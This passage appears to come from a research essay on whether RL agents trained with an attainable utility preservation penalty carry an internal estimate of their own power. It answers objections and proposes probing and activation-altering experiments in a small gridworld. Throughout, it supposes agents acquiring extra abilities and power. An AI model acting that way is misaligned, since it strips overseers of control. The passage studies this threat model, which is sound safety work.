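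The counting objection doesn't affect the worry about a carried estimate. An agent with a bonus for mean attainable value seeks power because of the objective it actually has, so the argument doesn't depend on what it would do under a rearranged one. Thorstad's demand that a threat should survive easy fixes is harder to meet. Designers can test the sign of a penalty in a small gridworld before a long training run, keep the Q-network separate from the policy, and delete the network afterwards. Also, with a small weight on $G$, the agent takes extra abilities only when it has to give up almost nothing else to get them, which falls far short of disempowering anyone.

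### Looking for the estimate inside an agent

These arguments leave open what a trained network represents. Song and colleagues' method can detect from transcripts that an agent has gained access to something, but not whether the agent's network contains an estimate of its own abilities. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* examines internal representations, but in a reward model, which scores text and takes no actions in an environment.

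Researchers could run a direct test in a world small enough to calculate mean attainable value exactly. They would train some policies with an AUP penalty and others without one, then fit a simple predictor to each network's activations to see how well it recovers the mean. If the predictor were more accurate for the penalized policies, that would support the first two premises. If it worked equally well for both groups, that would support the reply that capable agents form such estimates anyway.

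A successful predictor would show only that the information is present, since networks often contain information that doesn't affect their output. The researchers would also have to alter the activations to raise or lower the predicted value, and check whether the agent's choices change. If a policy that had learned to keep its power steady began to acquire more after a small change like this, the worry would have experimental support. If altering the activations had no effect on its choices, the policy would probably not be using the estimate at all.
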